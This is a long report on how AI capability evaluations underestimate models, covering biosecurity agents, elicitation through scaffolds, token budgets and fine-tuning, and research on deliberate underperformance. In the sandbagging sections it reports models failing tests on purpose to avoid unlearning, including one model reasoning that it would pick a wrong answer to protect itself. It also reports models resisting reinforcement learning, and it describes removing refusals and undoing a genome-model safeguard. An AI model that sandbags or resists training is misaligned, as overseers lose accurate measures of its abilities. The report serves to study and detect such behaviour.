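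Researchers can also check a new design with other software, for instance by predicting a protein's shape and comparing it with that of a known protein. This is quick and inexpensive, but any error in the software carries over into the result.

Laboratory tests are the most convincing. Lee and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers used genome models to design working bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria). A responsible evaluator can't test a dangerous design this way, because the test would require making it. The evaluator has to test harmless designs and assume, as with WMDP's milder questions, that the ability carries over to dangerous ones.

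Most developers of biological models don't test for danger in any of these ways. *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* (Righetti, Lukosiute and Black, 2026), an analysis for the Centre for the Governance of AI, notes that more than 100 researchers have endorsed a commitment to safety testing before release. It cites an Epoch AI estimate that developers ran such tests for fewer than 2.5% of the models they released.

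### Agents that operate biological tools

A biological design model can't explain its output or correct a user's mistakes, and running one usually takes specialist skill. A language agent may be able to supply that skill. In the combined system, the agent reads instructions and writes code while the design model produces sequences, but a question-answering test measures only the agent's abilities.

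Lee and colleagues at RAND found that their agents were better at choosing biological software than at operating it. To test how well the agents chose tools, they wrote 32 plain questions that named a function, such as predicting a protein's structure, and 29 scenario questions that described a biological project with some element of risk. The agents answered every question in both multiple-choice and open-ended form, and could search the web.

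The long list of options made it hard to guess correctly, and the open-ended scores on the plain questions were only slightly lower. The project descriptions made more difference. Many scores on the scenarios were between 30% and 70%, compared with around 80% on the plain questions. Refusals explain part of the drop, but agents that answered nearly everything also did worse. The two sets contain different questions, so some of the difference may be due to harder material in the scenarios.

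For the practical part, Lee and colleagues gave the agents the code for two tools. One task was to reproduce a published calculation about a viral protein. The other was to use a design model to produce a new version of a given protein. The agents had ten attempts at each version of each task.

Many of the agents that attempted the first task had high success rates. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, probably two of the strongest models, mostly refused the tasks that involved viruses or were blocked by a filter. Both did well, as did Gemini 3.1 Pro, on a version of the design task that used a harmless fluorescent protein. Refusals had lowered Opus 4.7's score even on the plain questions, so anyone who looked only at that score would have underrated its ability to use the design tool.

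Many failures came from one small mistake in an otherwise sensible attempt. Grok 4.3 often gave up on the design task because the computer had no graphics processors, although the instructions said an ordinary processor would be enough. Lee and colleagues think a short reply from a user could probably have corrected this. As with ABC-Bench's robot scripts, a little ordinary help might raise results above the score for unaided work. But extra biological detail in the instructions didn't reliably help, and on one protein the agents did worse with more of it.

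Lee and colleagues designed the tasks to measure whether an agent could run the tools, not whether the resulting proteins would work. Some designs had predicted shapes close to the original protein's, but nobody made them in a laboratory.

Suppose, for illustration, that an agent runs a design model correctly in 80% of attempts and that 1% of the resulting proteins work. Then 0.8% of attempts produce a working protein. A perfect agent would raise this only to 1%, whereas a design model that produced twice as many working proteins would raise it to 1.6%. Once agents are fairly reliable, improving the design model matters far more than improving the agent further, and neither quizzes nor coding tasks measure the design model's quality. Agents can still help by producing many more designs, if someone can test them.

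Righetti and colleagues argue that agents could modify biological models or build new ones, as well as run existing tools, and that this is largely ordinary software engineering. In a small case study, one of them, an AI engineer with no background in biology, used a coding agent over a weekend to partly undo a safeguard in a public genome model, though the model's improvement on sequences held back for testing wasn't statistically significant. Righetti and colleagues think the risk from that model is probably low, because other public models already outperform it.

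The case study had no comparison group, so it can't show how much the agent contributed. But it does show that existing tests may miss the ability to help people modify or build biological tools. According to Righetti and colleagues, most leading companies test whether their language models give out dangerous biological information or help people run such tools, but don't appear to test systematically whether the models help people modify or build them. A model could do badly on virology questions and still be excellent at building biological models.

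How dangerous this would be depends partly on data. Righetti and colleagues estimate that AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's model for predicting protein structures, probably cost about $1 million to train, while the public collection of protein structures it learned from cost about $12 billion to assemble. If good data is the main limit on harmful biological models, better coding agents will add less risk than their skill suggests. Righetti and colleagues think data may well be a strong limit, but expect it to matter more for some biological problems than others.

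## Elicitation studies: how far scores rise when the same model is tested better

Resizing the BabyVision pictures raised four models' scores without changing the models. The "elicitation gap" is evaluators' term for the difference between a model's recorded test score and the score it reaches with better elicitation. The gap nearly always indicates an underestimate, because evaluators who try several methods keep the best result. Its size and source are therefore the important things to establish.

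The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests leading models, runs experiments to measure how far better testing raises a model's scores. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* lists methods ranging from better prompts to having copies of a model criticise one another's work. It reports that these methods can improve performance as much as training a model with 5 to 20 times more computing power.

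### CyberSecEval 2 and Project Naptime

*CyberSecEval 2* (Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues, 2024) presents a set of security tests developed at Meta. In some of them, a model gets a short program with a flaw and must find an input that triggers it. A generator writes most of the programs at random so that a model can't have memorised the answers. The evaluator then runs each program to see whether the model's input works.

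Bhatt and colleagues contrasted their approach with multiple-choice tests such as WMDP, because theirs measures what a model can do. But their test was still like a quiz. The model saw the whole program and had to reply with a single answer in a fixed format, without writing out any reasoning or running the program. Bhatt and colleagues used GPT-4 Turbo because GPT-4 didn't support that format.

The scores were low. GPT-4 Turbo averaged 0.05 out of 1 on the tests involving buffer overflows, a common flaw in which a program writes more data into a part of its memory than fits there. Bhatt and colleagues concluded that the models weren't likely to disrupt cyber attack and defence in their current state, but expected scores to rise as models got better at coding.

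Later that year, Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's Project Zero security team, argued that the format made the tests unrealistically hard. Human researchers form a guess, test it and revise it, often many times. Glazunov and Brand therefore tested models with Project Naptime, a scaffold that lets a model reason at length, browse the code, run Python scripts and watch the program in a debugger. Each attempt could take up to 16 steps, and the scaffold automatically checked whether it succeeded. They also reran the original format with up to 20 attempts per task.

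The table shows the scores on the buffer-overflow tests.

| Model | Original format, 1 attempt | Original format, 20 attempts | Naptime, 1 attempt | Naptime, 10 attempts | Naptime, 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.01 | 0.19 | 0.04 | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.14 | 0.26 |

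Extra attempts alone don't explain GPT-4 Turbo's improvement. It scored only 0.20 with twenty attempts in the original format, compared with 0.71 in a single 16-step attempt with Naptime, even though the twenty attempts gave it more replies. Every success in the repeated original-format runs was a partial solution worth half a mark, so GPT-4 Turbo's 0.20 means it half-solved about 40% of the tasks and fully solved none.

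Since the models and tasks stayed the same, the rest of the gain must come from how Glazunov and Brand ran the test. But Naptime changed the answer format, the tools and the feedback at once, so we can't tell from the comparison how much GPT-4 Turbo would have gained just from being allowed to reason. GPT-3.5 Turbo barely improved with the same tools (0.19 to 0.21 with twenty attempts), so the scaffold alone wasn't enough to solve the tasks.

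Even the Naptime scores understate what the smaller models can do, because the prompt never mentioned that the program had a flaw to exploit. Adding one sentence to mention this raised Gemini 1.5 Flash's score with twenty attempts from 0.26 to as much as 0.72. Glazunov and Brand expected GPT-3.5 Turbo to improve similarly, though they also found that smaller models had trouble using several tools in sequence.

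On a second set of tests, covering a wider range of memory flaws, the improvement was smaller and harder to interpret. GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.16 in the original format. A more reliable way of detecting crashes doubled this to 0.32, and one attempt with Naptime scored 0.36, so most of the single-attempt gain came from better crash detection. With twenty attempts, Naptime reached 0.76, compared with 0.42 in the original format. Glazunov and Brand then noticed that some programs had an easy solution the test's designers hadn't intended. Removing it lowered the twenty-attempt scores to 0.55 with Naptime and 0.32 in the original format, so some of the successes that better elicitation produced had little to do with the skill being tested.

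Glazunov and Brand thought the models still needed substantial progress before they could affect security researchers' daily work. Every test program was sure to contain a flaw, while much of a researcher's work is finding the right place to look. Bhatt and colleagues may therefore have been right about the models of 2024, even though the low scores they reported were poor evidence for their conclusion.

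The conclusion is now out of date. *The Rise of Autonomous Vulnerability Research Capabilities in LLMs*, an article by Irregular, a company that tests the security of AI systems, reports that Google's later system Big Sleep has found more than 70 vulnerabilities in widely used software such as SQLite and FFmpeg. In 2026 AISI had several leading models look for security weaknesses, and all of them found some worth patching. One weakness involved five steps, and AISI's engineers thought a routine review would probably have missed it. In May 2026 AISI reported that the latest models did so well on its narrower hacking tasks that AISI could measure their limits only by capping how much text they could process.

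### Spurious and real bottlenecks

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI agents, offers guidelines for deciding whether to fix the cause of a failure or accept it as a limit of the model. It calls a failure "spurious" if it has an easy fix that would work on nearly any task. Examples include a software bug that cuts off the instructions, an ethical refusal, and a habit of submitting answers unchecked with plenty of budget left. A "real" failure, such as misunderstanding a difficult technical concept or forgetting the goal, has no obvious fix.

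METR also describes "tradeoffs", where a fix that helps on one task may hurt performance on others. For instance, an agent that carefully checks every step may run out of budget, but if the evaluator tells it to check less, it may make more mistakes on other tasks.

The evaluator first uses a set of practice tasks to improve the prompts, tools and training, then tests the model on a separate set for the final score. In the final run, the evaluator corrects spurious failures but leaves real ones uncorrected. To tell them apart, METR suggests asking whether an attentive person without specialist knowledge could spot and correct the problem, and whether the model keeps making the same mistake in the same direction.

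This still leaves a lot to judgement. Suppose an agent has a 50% chance of success on every task, and an evaluator mistakes each failure for a spurious one and reruns it once. The score will rise to 75% even though the elicitation hasn't improved. METR asks reviewers to check the runs that count as failures, which mainly guards against scores that are too low. It also describes its categories as informed guesses that it hasn't tested in experiments.

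By this standard, the ban on reasoning in CyberSecEval 2 and the missing sentence in the Naptime prompt were spurious bottlenecks, but the smaller models' trouble with tools may have been a real one.

Refusals can completely hide a model's ability. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* compares two versions of the same OpenAI model on a dual-use DNA design task. The version intended for launch refused outright, while a version without the trained refusals scored higher than any model SecureBio had tested before.

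It isn't always clear what counts as a refusal, though. When SecureBio tested GPT-5.5 on protein-design tasks, the model sometimes said it couldn't help but then did much of the work. On one task it stated a refusal in every run but still earned marks. Discarding those runs would have left nothing to score, and giving them zero would have hidden what the model did.

### Scaffolds and coding scores

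Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet on SWE-bench Verified, the software-repair benchmark whose scores PACE tries to predict. They used a deliberately simple scaffold that gave the model a command line, Python, a file editor and up to 50 messages, and the model solved about 33% of the tasks. The same model solved 62.2% with the best public scaffold known to use it.

The simple scaffold already had tools, so the 29-point gap doesn't measure the difference between having tools and having none. Pimpale and colleagues explain that the best scaffolds usually give a model more freedom or more computing power. Many also include knowledge of the benchmark, such as separate prompts for locating a bug, writing tests and trying again, so part of the gap may not carry over to other work. An attacker could write similar prompts for another kind of task, but would have to understand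 that task well.

Pimpale and colleagues forecast that agents would score 54% on SWE-bench Verified by January 2026 with simple scaffolds and 87% with the best ones. For Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, they forecast 55% and 66%. They suspect the Cybench gap was smaller because people had put much less effort into scaffolds for it. A small measured gap can therefore reflect a lack of effort to improve the scaffolds.

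*Proof of Time* (2026) comes closer to isolating the effect of tools. In its tasks, models judge scientific ideas, and agents can consult a fixed collection of older material that doesn't contain the answers. On one group of tasks, accuracy rose from nearly zero without tools to about two-thirds with them, but the effect varied greatly between groups.

Giving a model tools sometimes doesn't raise its score. GPT-5.6 Sol scored about 68% on World-Class Bio, SecureBio's test of very rare expert knowledge, apparently both with and without OpenAI's Codex scaffold. This may be because the answers depend mainly on what the model has learned, and a programming environment wouldn't supply missing knowledge.

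### More attempts and larger budgets

Evaluators measure the effect of extra attempts with "pass@*k*", the probability that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. If an agent makes *n* attempts at a task and *c* of them succeed, the estimate is

pass@*k* = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*)/C(*n*, *k*),

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* attempts from *n*. For an agent that succeeds in 3 of 12 attempts, pass@1 is 0.25 and pass@4 is about 0.75.

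Even a small computing budget can raise scores substantially. In *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) tested an open model, Qwen2.5-Coder with 32 billion parameters, on 36 hacking challenges from a competition for high-school students. The basic agent solved 58% in one attempt. With less than $36 of computing and no outside help, they raised this to above 81%. The most effective method was to have the model revise its own instructions after each failure, which worked better than repeating the task.

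These gains depend on being able to try again. Someone studying a copy of a program on their own computer can fail as often as they like, but a live system may lock them out or alert its owner. Wei and colleagues therefore measured attacks on live systems by pass@1, the success rate on a single attempt, and most of these gains disappear there.

Evaluators can also let each attempt run longer. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (2026), joint work with Irregular, found that recent models could make good use of token budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual. AISI allowed up to 50 million tokens per attempt, and models solved about 8% of its tasks only after the first 10 million. Older models gained less from the larger budget. The average run cost only about $10, so a tight token limit can hide abilities that an attacker could easily afford to use.

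The success rate rose by roughly the same amount each time the token budget doubled. In AISI's example, a model succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million, a gain of about 5.4 percentage points per doubling. If the trend continued, another 25 points would take a budget of 1.25 billion tokens, so finding a model's true maximum could become very expensive.

Longer tasks need more tokens, so a token limit cuts them off first. In AISI's *More compute, more capability* (2026), the leading models' estimated "time horizon" on hacking tasks rose from about 2 hours with a budget of 2.5 million tokens to about 14 hours with 50 million. AISI defines the time horizon as the length of task, in skilled human working time, that a model completes 80% of the time. No model finished a simulated network attack that would take an expert roughly 20 hours with fewer than 30 million tokens.

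A fixed token budget can also hide how fast models are improving, because newer models gain more from extra tokens. For models released over the previous year, the trend in time horizons was about 60% steeper with 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million. An evaluator who kept the old limit to make scores comparable would therefore underestimate the newest models most.

Larger budgets also raised scores on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions, by about 22%. A question-answering test can therefore understate ability if the evaluator stops the model too early. But on HealthBench, a healthcare test, every model's score levelled off within its usual budget. AISI thinks extra computing helps most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running code.

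*Beyond Success Rate* (2026) supports this explanation. Agents with larger budgets solved more of the hacking challenges in Cybench, but were not meaningfully better at investigating attacks as defenders. Many of the extra searches came after the agent had missed a key piece of evidence. A larger budget would probably also help less with laboratory biology, where results are hard to check.

Using all the available tokens in one long run may not get the most out of a model, either. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) tested four agent systems on four benchmarks with between 100,000 and 100 million tokens. It rated solutions on the Elo scale used in chess, where a 400-point lead means odds of 10 to 1. If one of two equally able competitors makes ten independent attempts and the other makes one, the first has 10-to-1 odds of producing the best attempt. Using ten times as many tokens on separate attempts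 therefore gains 400 points.

An agent that learns from its mistakes during a long run can gain more than 400 points per tenfold increase, and the agents did at first. Once their gains fell below that rate, starting separate runs was more effective. An evaluator who tests only one very long attempt may therefore still underestimate the model.

### What fine-tuning adds

Fine-tuning, or further training of a finished model, can raise scores by making the model more willing to answer or better at the task. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) tested how much it could improve gpt-oss-120b before OpenAI released the model for anyone to download. They imagined an attacker with technical expertise and a computing budget in the millions of dollars. They first trained the model to stop refusing, then trained it to do biology tasks using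 a web browser.

One of their biology tests requires long written answers about the stages of creating a biological threat. The original model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the retrained model scored above the experts' baseline of about 20%.

Even after the training, the model still did worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures, although Wallace and colleagues had created training data specifically for that skill. They attribute most of the improvement in biology to fewer refusals and to browsing. Having several copies of the model vote on multiple-choice answers didn't help. Voting can correct random errors, but not a mistake that most of the copies make.

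Fine-tuning added much less in cybersecurity. After training on 264 hacking challenges, the model did slightly better on professional-level ones, but the difference was within the margin of error. It had never refused these tasks before training, and browsing helped it make progress only 4% of the time. None of the other methods Wallace and colleagues tried, such as choosing the best of several possible next steps, added more than four percentage points. They estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional set.

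Wei and colleagues had more success with training: their model improved on challenges it hadn't seen after they fine-tuned it on just 33 of its own successful attempts. This is probably because they used an older model and easier challenges, whereas gpt-oss had already had extensive training as an agent. Wallace and colleagues also acknowledge that they used fairly simple scaffolds, so their scores may still understate what gpt-oss could do.

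### Does elicitation reveal ability or add it?

A sceptic could object that heavy elicitation measures the evaluator's work. If a student fails an exam, takes a month of lessons and then passes, we wouldn't say the student knew the material all along. A thousand training examples or an expertly designed scaffold might likewise give the model an ability it lacked.

*On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) distinguishes making a model more likely to do things it can already do from expanding the range of things it can do. The training method doesn't determine which has happened. Copying good demonstrations can teach a model something new, while training by trial and error may only strengthen what it could already do.

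The model's initial score also can't show whether an ability is hidden or missing, because the score can be zero in both cases. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) proposes looking at how the model learns. If the ability is already there, a small amount of data and computing may be enough to bring it out.

By this standard, Wei and colleagues' self-training seems to have revealed ability the model already had, since it used only 33 examples, all produced by the model. Wallace and colleagues' biology training mixed revealing with teaching. They removed refusals, which reveals knowledge, but they also trained the model on WMDP's biology and chemistry questions and on laboratory procedures into which OpenAI's o3 had inserted errors. After that training, a high WMDP score would be very weak evidence of what the original model knew.

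A scaffold, the software around a model, doesn't change the model itself, and Harding and Sharadin count it among the conditions in which a model may show an ability. Taken too far, this view would credit any model with an ability even if the scaffold contained the solution. Evaluators can check for that by giving the same scaffold to a weaker model, as Glazunov and Brand did with GPT-3.5 Turbo. GPT-4 Turbo evidently contributed something to the buffer-overflow tests that the tools didn't provide.

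The usual reply to the sceptic is that the distinction doesn't matter for safety, because a determined user can do whatever the evaluator did. METR makes a similar case, and adds that active elicitation makes it harder to tune a capable model to fail a particular test and pass it off as weak. Further training can also sometimes stop a model from underperforming deliberately.

This is convincing for prompts, scaffolds and $10 runs, which are within reach of almost anyone, but less so for expensive training. Few attackers have the money and expertise that Wallace and colleagues assumed, and those who use a model through a company's website usually can't retrain it at will. AISI therefore considers the skill, knowledge and computing power of different kinds of attacker when it interprets elicitation results.

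The reply also leaves open how much of the danger comes from the model. Wei and colleagues ruled out outside help in their experiments partly because outside knowledge makes it unclear whether the model is responsible for the result. An attacker who already has the data to teach one model a dangerous skill could perhaps teach it to another. To find out what a new model adds, evaluators would have to put the same effort into the alternatives. Wallace and colleagues compared their retrained gpt-oss with other open models and found at most a small increase in biological ability, but they didn't retrain the other models, so even that may be an overestimate.

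## Models that underperform on purpose, and whether the answer format matters

Better prompts, tools and training bring out a model's best performance only if the model isn't sandbagging, or underperforming on purpose. Sandbagging is harder to notice than a refusal because a deliberately wrong answer gets the same score as a real mistake and may look identical.

*Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) notes that the idea of underperforming on purpose is older than AI safety research. Van der Weij and colleagues formally defined it for AI evaluations in 2024. In one of their experiments, described in *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), they instructed a model to answer wrongly whenever the right answer might reveal dangerous information. The model did so, though it readily gave the right answers under other instructions.

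A model that fails on command hasn't decided to fail. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes three ways sandbagging could arise without such an instruction. A dishonest developer could train a model to fail the tests that would restrict its release. Careless training could have the same effect, for instance if a model trained not to refuse began giving poor answers instead. A model could also underperform because it had worked out for itself that a high score would lead to restrictions.

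### Wrong letters and broken programs

A model that knows the answer to a multiple-choice question can fail it on purpose just by choosing a different letter. If the question is 17 × 6 and the options are 92, 102, 112 and 119, the model can work out 102 and answer 112, and nobody could tell this from an ordinary mistake. Failing a programming task is just as easy, since an empty file scores zero, but failing believably takes more work because the program has to run and its fault has to look like an honest mistake. Coding tests might therefore be harder to fail on purpose without being noticed.

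*Finding Ceiling of Evaluation-Awareness* (Chaudhary, 2026) compared the two kinds of test. Three models each had access to a set of questions and a document about the evaluation. The document gave the model a reason to do badly, because a high score would lead to unlearning. The exception was a control version, in which a low score would lead to unlearning. Chaudhary began with a short, plain document, then had another language model rewrite it for up to ten rounds to push the scores down as far as possible.

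The plain document made little difference. The largest drop was in Llama 3.3 70B's arithmetic score, from 98.2% to 93.8%. The table compares the control document with the rewritten ones.

| Test | Claude 3.5 Haiku | GPT-4o mini | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic (multiple-choice) | 99.8% → 26.5% | 97.8% → 4.0% | 98.2% → 8.3% |
| School maths problems (multiple-choice) | 94.7% → 17.5% | 93.2% → 39.8% | 96.0% → 23.2% |
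| Science and technical subjects (multiple-choice) | 80.3% → 57.3% | 81.8% → 68.2% | 73.5% → 33.3% |
| Coding | 87.2% → 86.6% | 82.9% → 54.9% | 86.6% → 0.0% |

Claude lost 73 points on arithmetic but solved only one fewer of the 164 coding problems. Llama's score on the same coding problems fell from 86.6% to zero, so testing with code does not reliably prevent sandbagging. The multiple-choice format can't fully explain the large drops, because all three models lost far less on science and technical subjects than on arithmetic.

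A score of zero could also mean that a model had stopped giving valid replies. Chaudhary left a fourth model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, out of the final results for this reason. Llama's zero looks more deliberate, because its written reasoning contained a plan to submit faulty programs and it did so every time.

GPT-4o mini often planned to fail but then answered correctly. Chaudhary took the questions each model got right with the control document and counted how often it planned to fail with the rewritten document but still gave the right answer. This happened on about 4% to 8% of arithmetic questions, 24% to 42% of school maths questions, and 42% to 78% of science and technical questions. On coding questions, it happened 63% of the time for GPT-4o mini and never for Llama. In one case, a model reasoned that it would choose B, $25,300, to protect itself, then submitted the correct answer, A, $23,000.

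Chaudhary concludes that sandbagging is easiest when a model has a definite answer and can give a different one with little effort. This fits the multiple-choice results but doesn't explain Llama's coding score. Chaudhary didn't measure the gap between plans and answers for Claude, so we don't know whether it planned to write faulty code and failed, or never planned to.

The models may have taken the document as an instruction to do badly. Chaudhary argues against this with an experiment that replaced the reasoning behind 2,419 deliberate wrong answers with the same model's reasoning from the control condition. The answer became correct in 99.3% of cases. This is good evidence that the wrong answers depended on the written reasoning. But a model given correct reasoning will probably reach the correct answer whatever its earlier motive was, so the experiment can't show whether the models were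 protecting themselves or following an instruction.

All three models date from 2024, and the rewritten documents came from a search for whatever lowered the scores most. The results therefore show how far a determined person could lower these models' scores, but provide little evidence about how often a model would sandbag in an ordinary evaluation.

### Scores below chance

Multiple-choice tests have one advantage here, because the evaluator knows what a guesser would score. Neuropsychologists use this to catch people who fake memory loss. They might show a patient 50 pictures, then present each one beside a new picture and ask which the patient has seen before. Someone with no memory of the pictures would get about 25 right. A patient who gets only 10 right must remember many of them and be avoiding the right answer.

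The same reasoning applies to a model. On 100 questions with four options each, a guesser gets 25 right on average, and the probability of 15 or fewer is

P(*X* ≤ 15) = Σ C(100, *i*) × 0.25<sup>*i*</sup> × 0.75<sup>100 − *i*</sup> ≈ 0.011,

where the sum runs from *i* = 0 to 15. So a guesser would score that low only about 1% of the time.

This check catches only a crude kind of sandbagging. Suppose a model knows a share *k* of the answers, gets all of those wrong on purpose and guesses the rest. Its expected score is (1 − *k*)/4, which falls to 15% only when *k* reaches 0.4. The check will usually miss a model that knows less than that. It will also miss a model that knows 80% of the answers and deliberately gets half of those wrong, because that model will score about 45%, like a model of middling ability that isn't sandbagging.

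In Chaudhary's experiment, GPT-4o mini scored 4% on arithmetic, which would be far below chance even if every question had ten options. With four options, the usual correction for guessing would give it a negative share of known answers, (0.04 − 0.25)/0.75 = −0.28. Claude's 26.5% would be almost exactly the 25% expected from guessing on four-option questions, so comparing its score with chance would miss the underperformance. The comparison doesn't help on an open-ended test, because a model that doesn't know the answers can score zero without underperforming on purpose.

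Cacioli (2026), in *Below-Chance Blindness*, tested the idea on three small models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. Each answered 500 questions in each of four subjects, first normally and then with an instruction to underperform. The questions had ten options, so chance was 10%. None of the twelve combinations of model and subject scored below chance, and the lowest score was 15.6%.

Qwen-2.5-7B and Phi-3.5-mini mostly gave the same answers as before, despite the instruction. Llama-3-8B followed it, but apparently by favouring certain answer positions instead of avoiding the right answer. It chose E or F for 58% of the questions. On physics questions whose correct answer was E, its accuracy rose by 32.7 percentage points when it was told to do badly.

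The models that ignored the instruction could still avoid right answers. When Cacioli asked them specifically for an unlikely option, their scores fell below chance in seven of eight cases, to as low as 2.4%. Llama's score stayed above chance even then. A general instruction to do badly doesn't specify how, and favouring one letter is perhaps the easiest way.

The questions might have caused the pattern, for example if their most tempting wrong options were often at E and F. *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (Cacioli, 2026) tested this by rotating the options on 2,000 questions, so that every option moved to a new letter. Llama still chose E about half the time. It got 72.1% right when the correct answer was at E and 4.3% when it was at A, compared with 38.0% overall when it answered normally.

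The main test Cacioli specified in advance was inconclusive, though. It required Llama to choose the same letter before and after the rotation on more than half of the questions, and Llama did so on 37.3%. The letters Llama chose most often stayed the same overall, but it often chose them on different questions.

Evaluators could look for this kind of sandbagging by measuring how evenly a model spreads its answers over the letters. If *p*<sub>i</sub> is the share of answers at letter *i*, the normalised entropy for ten options is

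*H* = −(Σ<sub>i</sub> *p*<sub>i</sub> ln *p*<sub>i</sub>)/ln 10.

The measure is 1 if the model uses all ten letters equally and 0 if it always picks the same one. Llama's value fell from 0.972 to 0.681 when it was underperforming. However, only one small model has shown this pattern. Honest models can also favour a letter, as the Gemma model favoured B in the medical triage experiment. Cacioli didn't measure how many honest models the check would wrongly flag. A more capable model might also avoid detection by spreading its wrong answers evenly.

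*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) tries to detect deliberate underperformance from which questions a model gets wrong. Researchers can estimate how hard each question is from the answers of many models. A weak but honest model should mostly get easy questions right and hard ones wrong, so a model that does the reverse looks suspicious. When set to a threshold that also flags 10% of honest runs, the check caught at least 90% of the runs in which a model held back selectively, but only 35% of those in which it held back on everything.

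A second check, which compared the model's estimated ability with its own past results, caught most of the rest. Together the two checks found 94% to 97% of the sandbagging runs. But the second check needs past results from tests where the model didn't sandbag, and an evaluator testing a new model before its release won't have any. These runs also came from models told to sandbag, and models trained to hide an ability are harder to catch.

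### The auditing game

Researchers can't easily check a method for detecting sandbagging if they don't know whether the model is sandbagging. They therefore use model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to have a flaw. One common type is the password-locked model, which does badly unless its prompt contains a password. Researchers can use the password to confirm that the model still has the ability.

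Taylor and colleagues used such models in a game, and AISI published the results in December 2025. A "red team" trained five models based on Llama 3.3 70B, two of which were sandbagging. To count as sandbagging, a model had to score at least 10 percentage points higher with its password than without it on at least one test. The red team also gave the honest models odd habits, such as switching languages or using too many double negatives, to cause false alarms. A "blue team" then had to work out which models were sandbagging and on which tests.

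The blue team first had 160 working hours to read the models' answers, try different prompts and use probes on their hidden states. It classified only one of the five models correctly, missing one sandbagger and labelling all three honest models as sandbaggers. It then had another 80 hours in which it could also train the models. This helped it find the sandbagger it had missed, but it still classified only two of the five correctly. Calling all five sandbaggers would also have got two right, and calling all five honest would have got three.

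Reading the models' answers helped little because the red team had trained its sandbaggers to imitate a weaker model, so their mistakes were much like those of a model that really is weak. The probes did better and correctly pointed to deception in one sandbagger on many tests. But the honest models' odd behavior also triggered the probes, and the blue team couldn't tell which results to trust.

Training was much better at removing sandbagging than at detecting it. Taylor and colleagues restored each sandbagging model's full performance by training it on a single correct demonstration from the test. The same training also raised the scores of some models that weren't sandbagging, so a rise in score wasn't proof of it. This uncertainty matters to an evaluator who wants to know whether a developer cheated, but less to one who only wants to know what the model can do. One example is too little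 to teach a model a subject, so in either case the higher score is probably closer to the model's real ability.

The demonstration had to come from a test on which the models were sandbagging, though. Training on other tests didn't work, and neither did training the models not to refuse. An evaluator with an answer key can produce a demonstration for a multiple-choice question in seconds. For a long agent task, someone would first have to complete the task correctly, which perhaps nobody should do if the task is truly dangerous.

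Taylor and colleagues covered only tests with clear right answers, so one demonstration may not be enough for open-ended work. They also warn that password-locked models may be easier to restore than a model that sandbags because of its own reasoning. But a model that has to reason its way to underperforming may reveal in writing that it is doing so, as Chaudhary's models usually did. Counting the practice round, the game involved ten models and one blue team, too few to estimate how often any of these methods would work.

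### When training fails to bring an ability back

Demonstrations show a model what to do. Reinforcement learning, which many developers also use to bring out abilities, depends on the model's own attempts. The model tries each task several times, and training makes its better attempts more likely. In one widely used method, an attempt with score *r*<sub>i</sub> receives a weight of

*A*<sub>i</sub> = (*r*<sub>i</sub> − *r̄*)/σ,

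where *r̄* is the average score of the group of attempts and σ is their standard deviation. If one of four attempts succeeds and scores 1 while the others score 0, the successful attempt gets a weight of about 1.73 and the others −0.58, so the model learns to do more of what worked. If all four score 0, no attempt is better than another and the model learns nothing.

A model that never makes a good attempt could therefore keep its ability hidden throughout training. In *Exploration Hacking*, Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) studied this with model organisms based on Qwen3-14B, an open model with 14 billion parameters. They trained some of these models to hold back on biology questions or coding tasks, then used reinforcement learning to try to recover the ability.

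On one coding test, a model that was only instructed to underperform returned to its normal level within 100 training steps, while a model specially trained to underperform stayed well below that level for more than 500. Another model deliberately underperformed on WMDP's biology questions only when the prompt was marked as an evaluation. During training that rewarded correct answers, it got better at the unmarked questions and worse at the marked ones.

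The type of task mattered here too. Models could keep their scores low more easily on multiple-choice questions than on coding tasks with several checks. One attempt at such a coding task might pass three checks out of ten and another five, so training can reward the better attempt even if neither is good. Partial credit didn't always prevent underperformance, though. One strongly trained model passed about 20% of the checks on a coding test when holding back and about 65% otherwise, and reinforcement learning didn't close the gap.

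If a developer's reinforcement learning fails to improve a model's score on a dangerous task, the model may still have the ability. Wallace and colleagues used this kind of training to estimate the worst that gpt-oss could do. Their conclusion depends on the model not having resisted the training, and there is no sign that it did.

Training on correct examples also restored these models' abilities, within 10 steps on the biology questions and in about 100 on the coding tasks, where the examples came from a smaller model. Jang and colleagues could also detect the resistance by reading the models' written reasoning, which contained plans to resist, and by making small random changes to the coding model's weights, which briefly raised its deliberately low scores. But the experiments used a single family of fairly small models, and Jang and colleagues expect that larger models could hide their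 resistance better.

### What models do without being told to fail

In nearly all of these experiments, researchers caused the underperformance through an instruction, an alarming document or special training. There is much less evidence that models sandbag unprompted. AISI found that models could sometimes sandbag when prompted but had no evidence that they tried to do so spontaneously, according to *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026), a summary of AISI's Frontier AI Trends Report by the law firm CMS. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested whether four leading models would sabotage safety research and confirmed no cases, though two of the models frequently refused to take part in the research.

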